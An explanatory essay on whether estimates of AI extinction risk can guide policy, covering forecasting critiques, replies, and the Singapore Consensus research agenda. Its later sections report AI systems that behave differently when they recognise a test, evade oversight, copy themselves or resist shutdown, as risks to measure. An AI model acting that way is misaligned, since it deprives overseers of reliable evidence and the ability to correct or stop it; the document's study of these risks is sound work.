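The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think governments should not base policy on estimates of the probability of extinction by AI. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they consider three ways to make such an estimate. The first is to use past events, as insurers do with car crashes, but no past event is similar enough to extinction by AI. The second is to calculate the risk from theory, as astronomers do for asteroids using physics, but nobody has a comparable theory of AI. The third is personal judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor regard as a feeling expressed as a number.

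They add that nobody can tell who is good at forecasting very rare events. Suppose a forecaster gives a 1% chance to each of many events whose true chance is 0.1%. Even if none of the first 300 happened, the forecaster could fairly blame bad luck, because that would occur about 5% of the time if 1% were right. There is no such series of events for extinction, and no one would be left to score the forecast if it happened. Narayanan doesn't object to forecasting in general. He co-authored the paper on the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, most of whose early questions concerned things people can check within a few years.

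Karger replies that without explicit probabilities, people find it much harder to see where they disagree about policy. A minister who spends nothing on AI safety is also acting on an estimate, and if the estimate is stated as 0.1%, others can at least ask for the reasons behind it. MIT's researchers go further and argue that a 10% chance of catastrophe within five years would be intolerable under most systems for governing risk. Their argument assumes that regulators can treat a panel's opinion like the measured failure rate of a valve, which Narayanan and Kapoor deny.

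Narayanan and Kapoor would prefer policies that make sense whatever the true probability is. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they emphasise resilience, so that society can absorb accidents and recover from them. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes their assumptions, including that advanced AI will spread slowly and that people can control it safely without aligning it. Narayanan and Kapoor's approach still depends on a forecast about AI, because relying on recovery is sensible only if the first great disaster is likely to leave people with the power to recover.

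Their case against basing a very costly decision on a single number is persuasive. A ten-year halt to AI development might look obviously right at a 20% risk of catastrophe and absurd at 0.12%, and the 22 forecasters who studied the question together could not agree which figure was closer. Their case is weaker against cheaper precautions. Keeping manual controls on the power grid would be worthwhile at either figure, since it would also help after a cyberattack or a solar storm.

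### What the Singapore Consensus asks for

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* says that assessing the risk of losing control of AI is still much more prediction than empirical science. It recommends that researchers make these assessments more concrete by measuring the abilities AI systems could use to undermine control, including evading oversight, persuading people, earning or seizing money and computing power, carrying out cyberattacks and doing AI research. It also recommends that they study how often and why systems use these abilities, and set clear red lines that developers can apply in practice.

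The Consensus recommends tracking early signs such as whether a system can copy itself, resist being shut down or improve the software that lets it act. It also borrows from nuclear safety and aviation, where engineers have to analyse accidents that have never happened. A developer would present a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe, with its assumptions stated and its evidence open to challenge. Since people could also lose control gradually, the Consensus calls for research on how AI accumulates economic, cultural and political influence, which no test of a single model would reveal.

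Such tests can make a system look safer than it is. A system might do worse things than testers find, and some systems behave differently when they recognise a test. For this reason, Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, decided that its evaluations of one Claude model could not provide reliable evidence of the model's alignment. The Consensus argues that outside testers therefore need deeper access to models, with arrangements that protect the developer's secrets.

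Even with better measurements, people might still disagree widely about the likelihood of extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute's 22 participants looked for a question that could settle their dispute by 2030. One of the best they found was whether independent testers would conclude that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The Consensus recommends that researchers track nearly the same signs. The participants expected the answer to narrow their 20-point gap by about one point.
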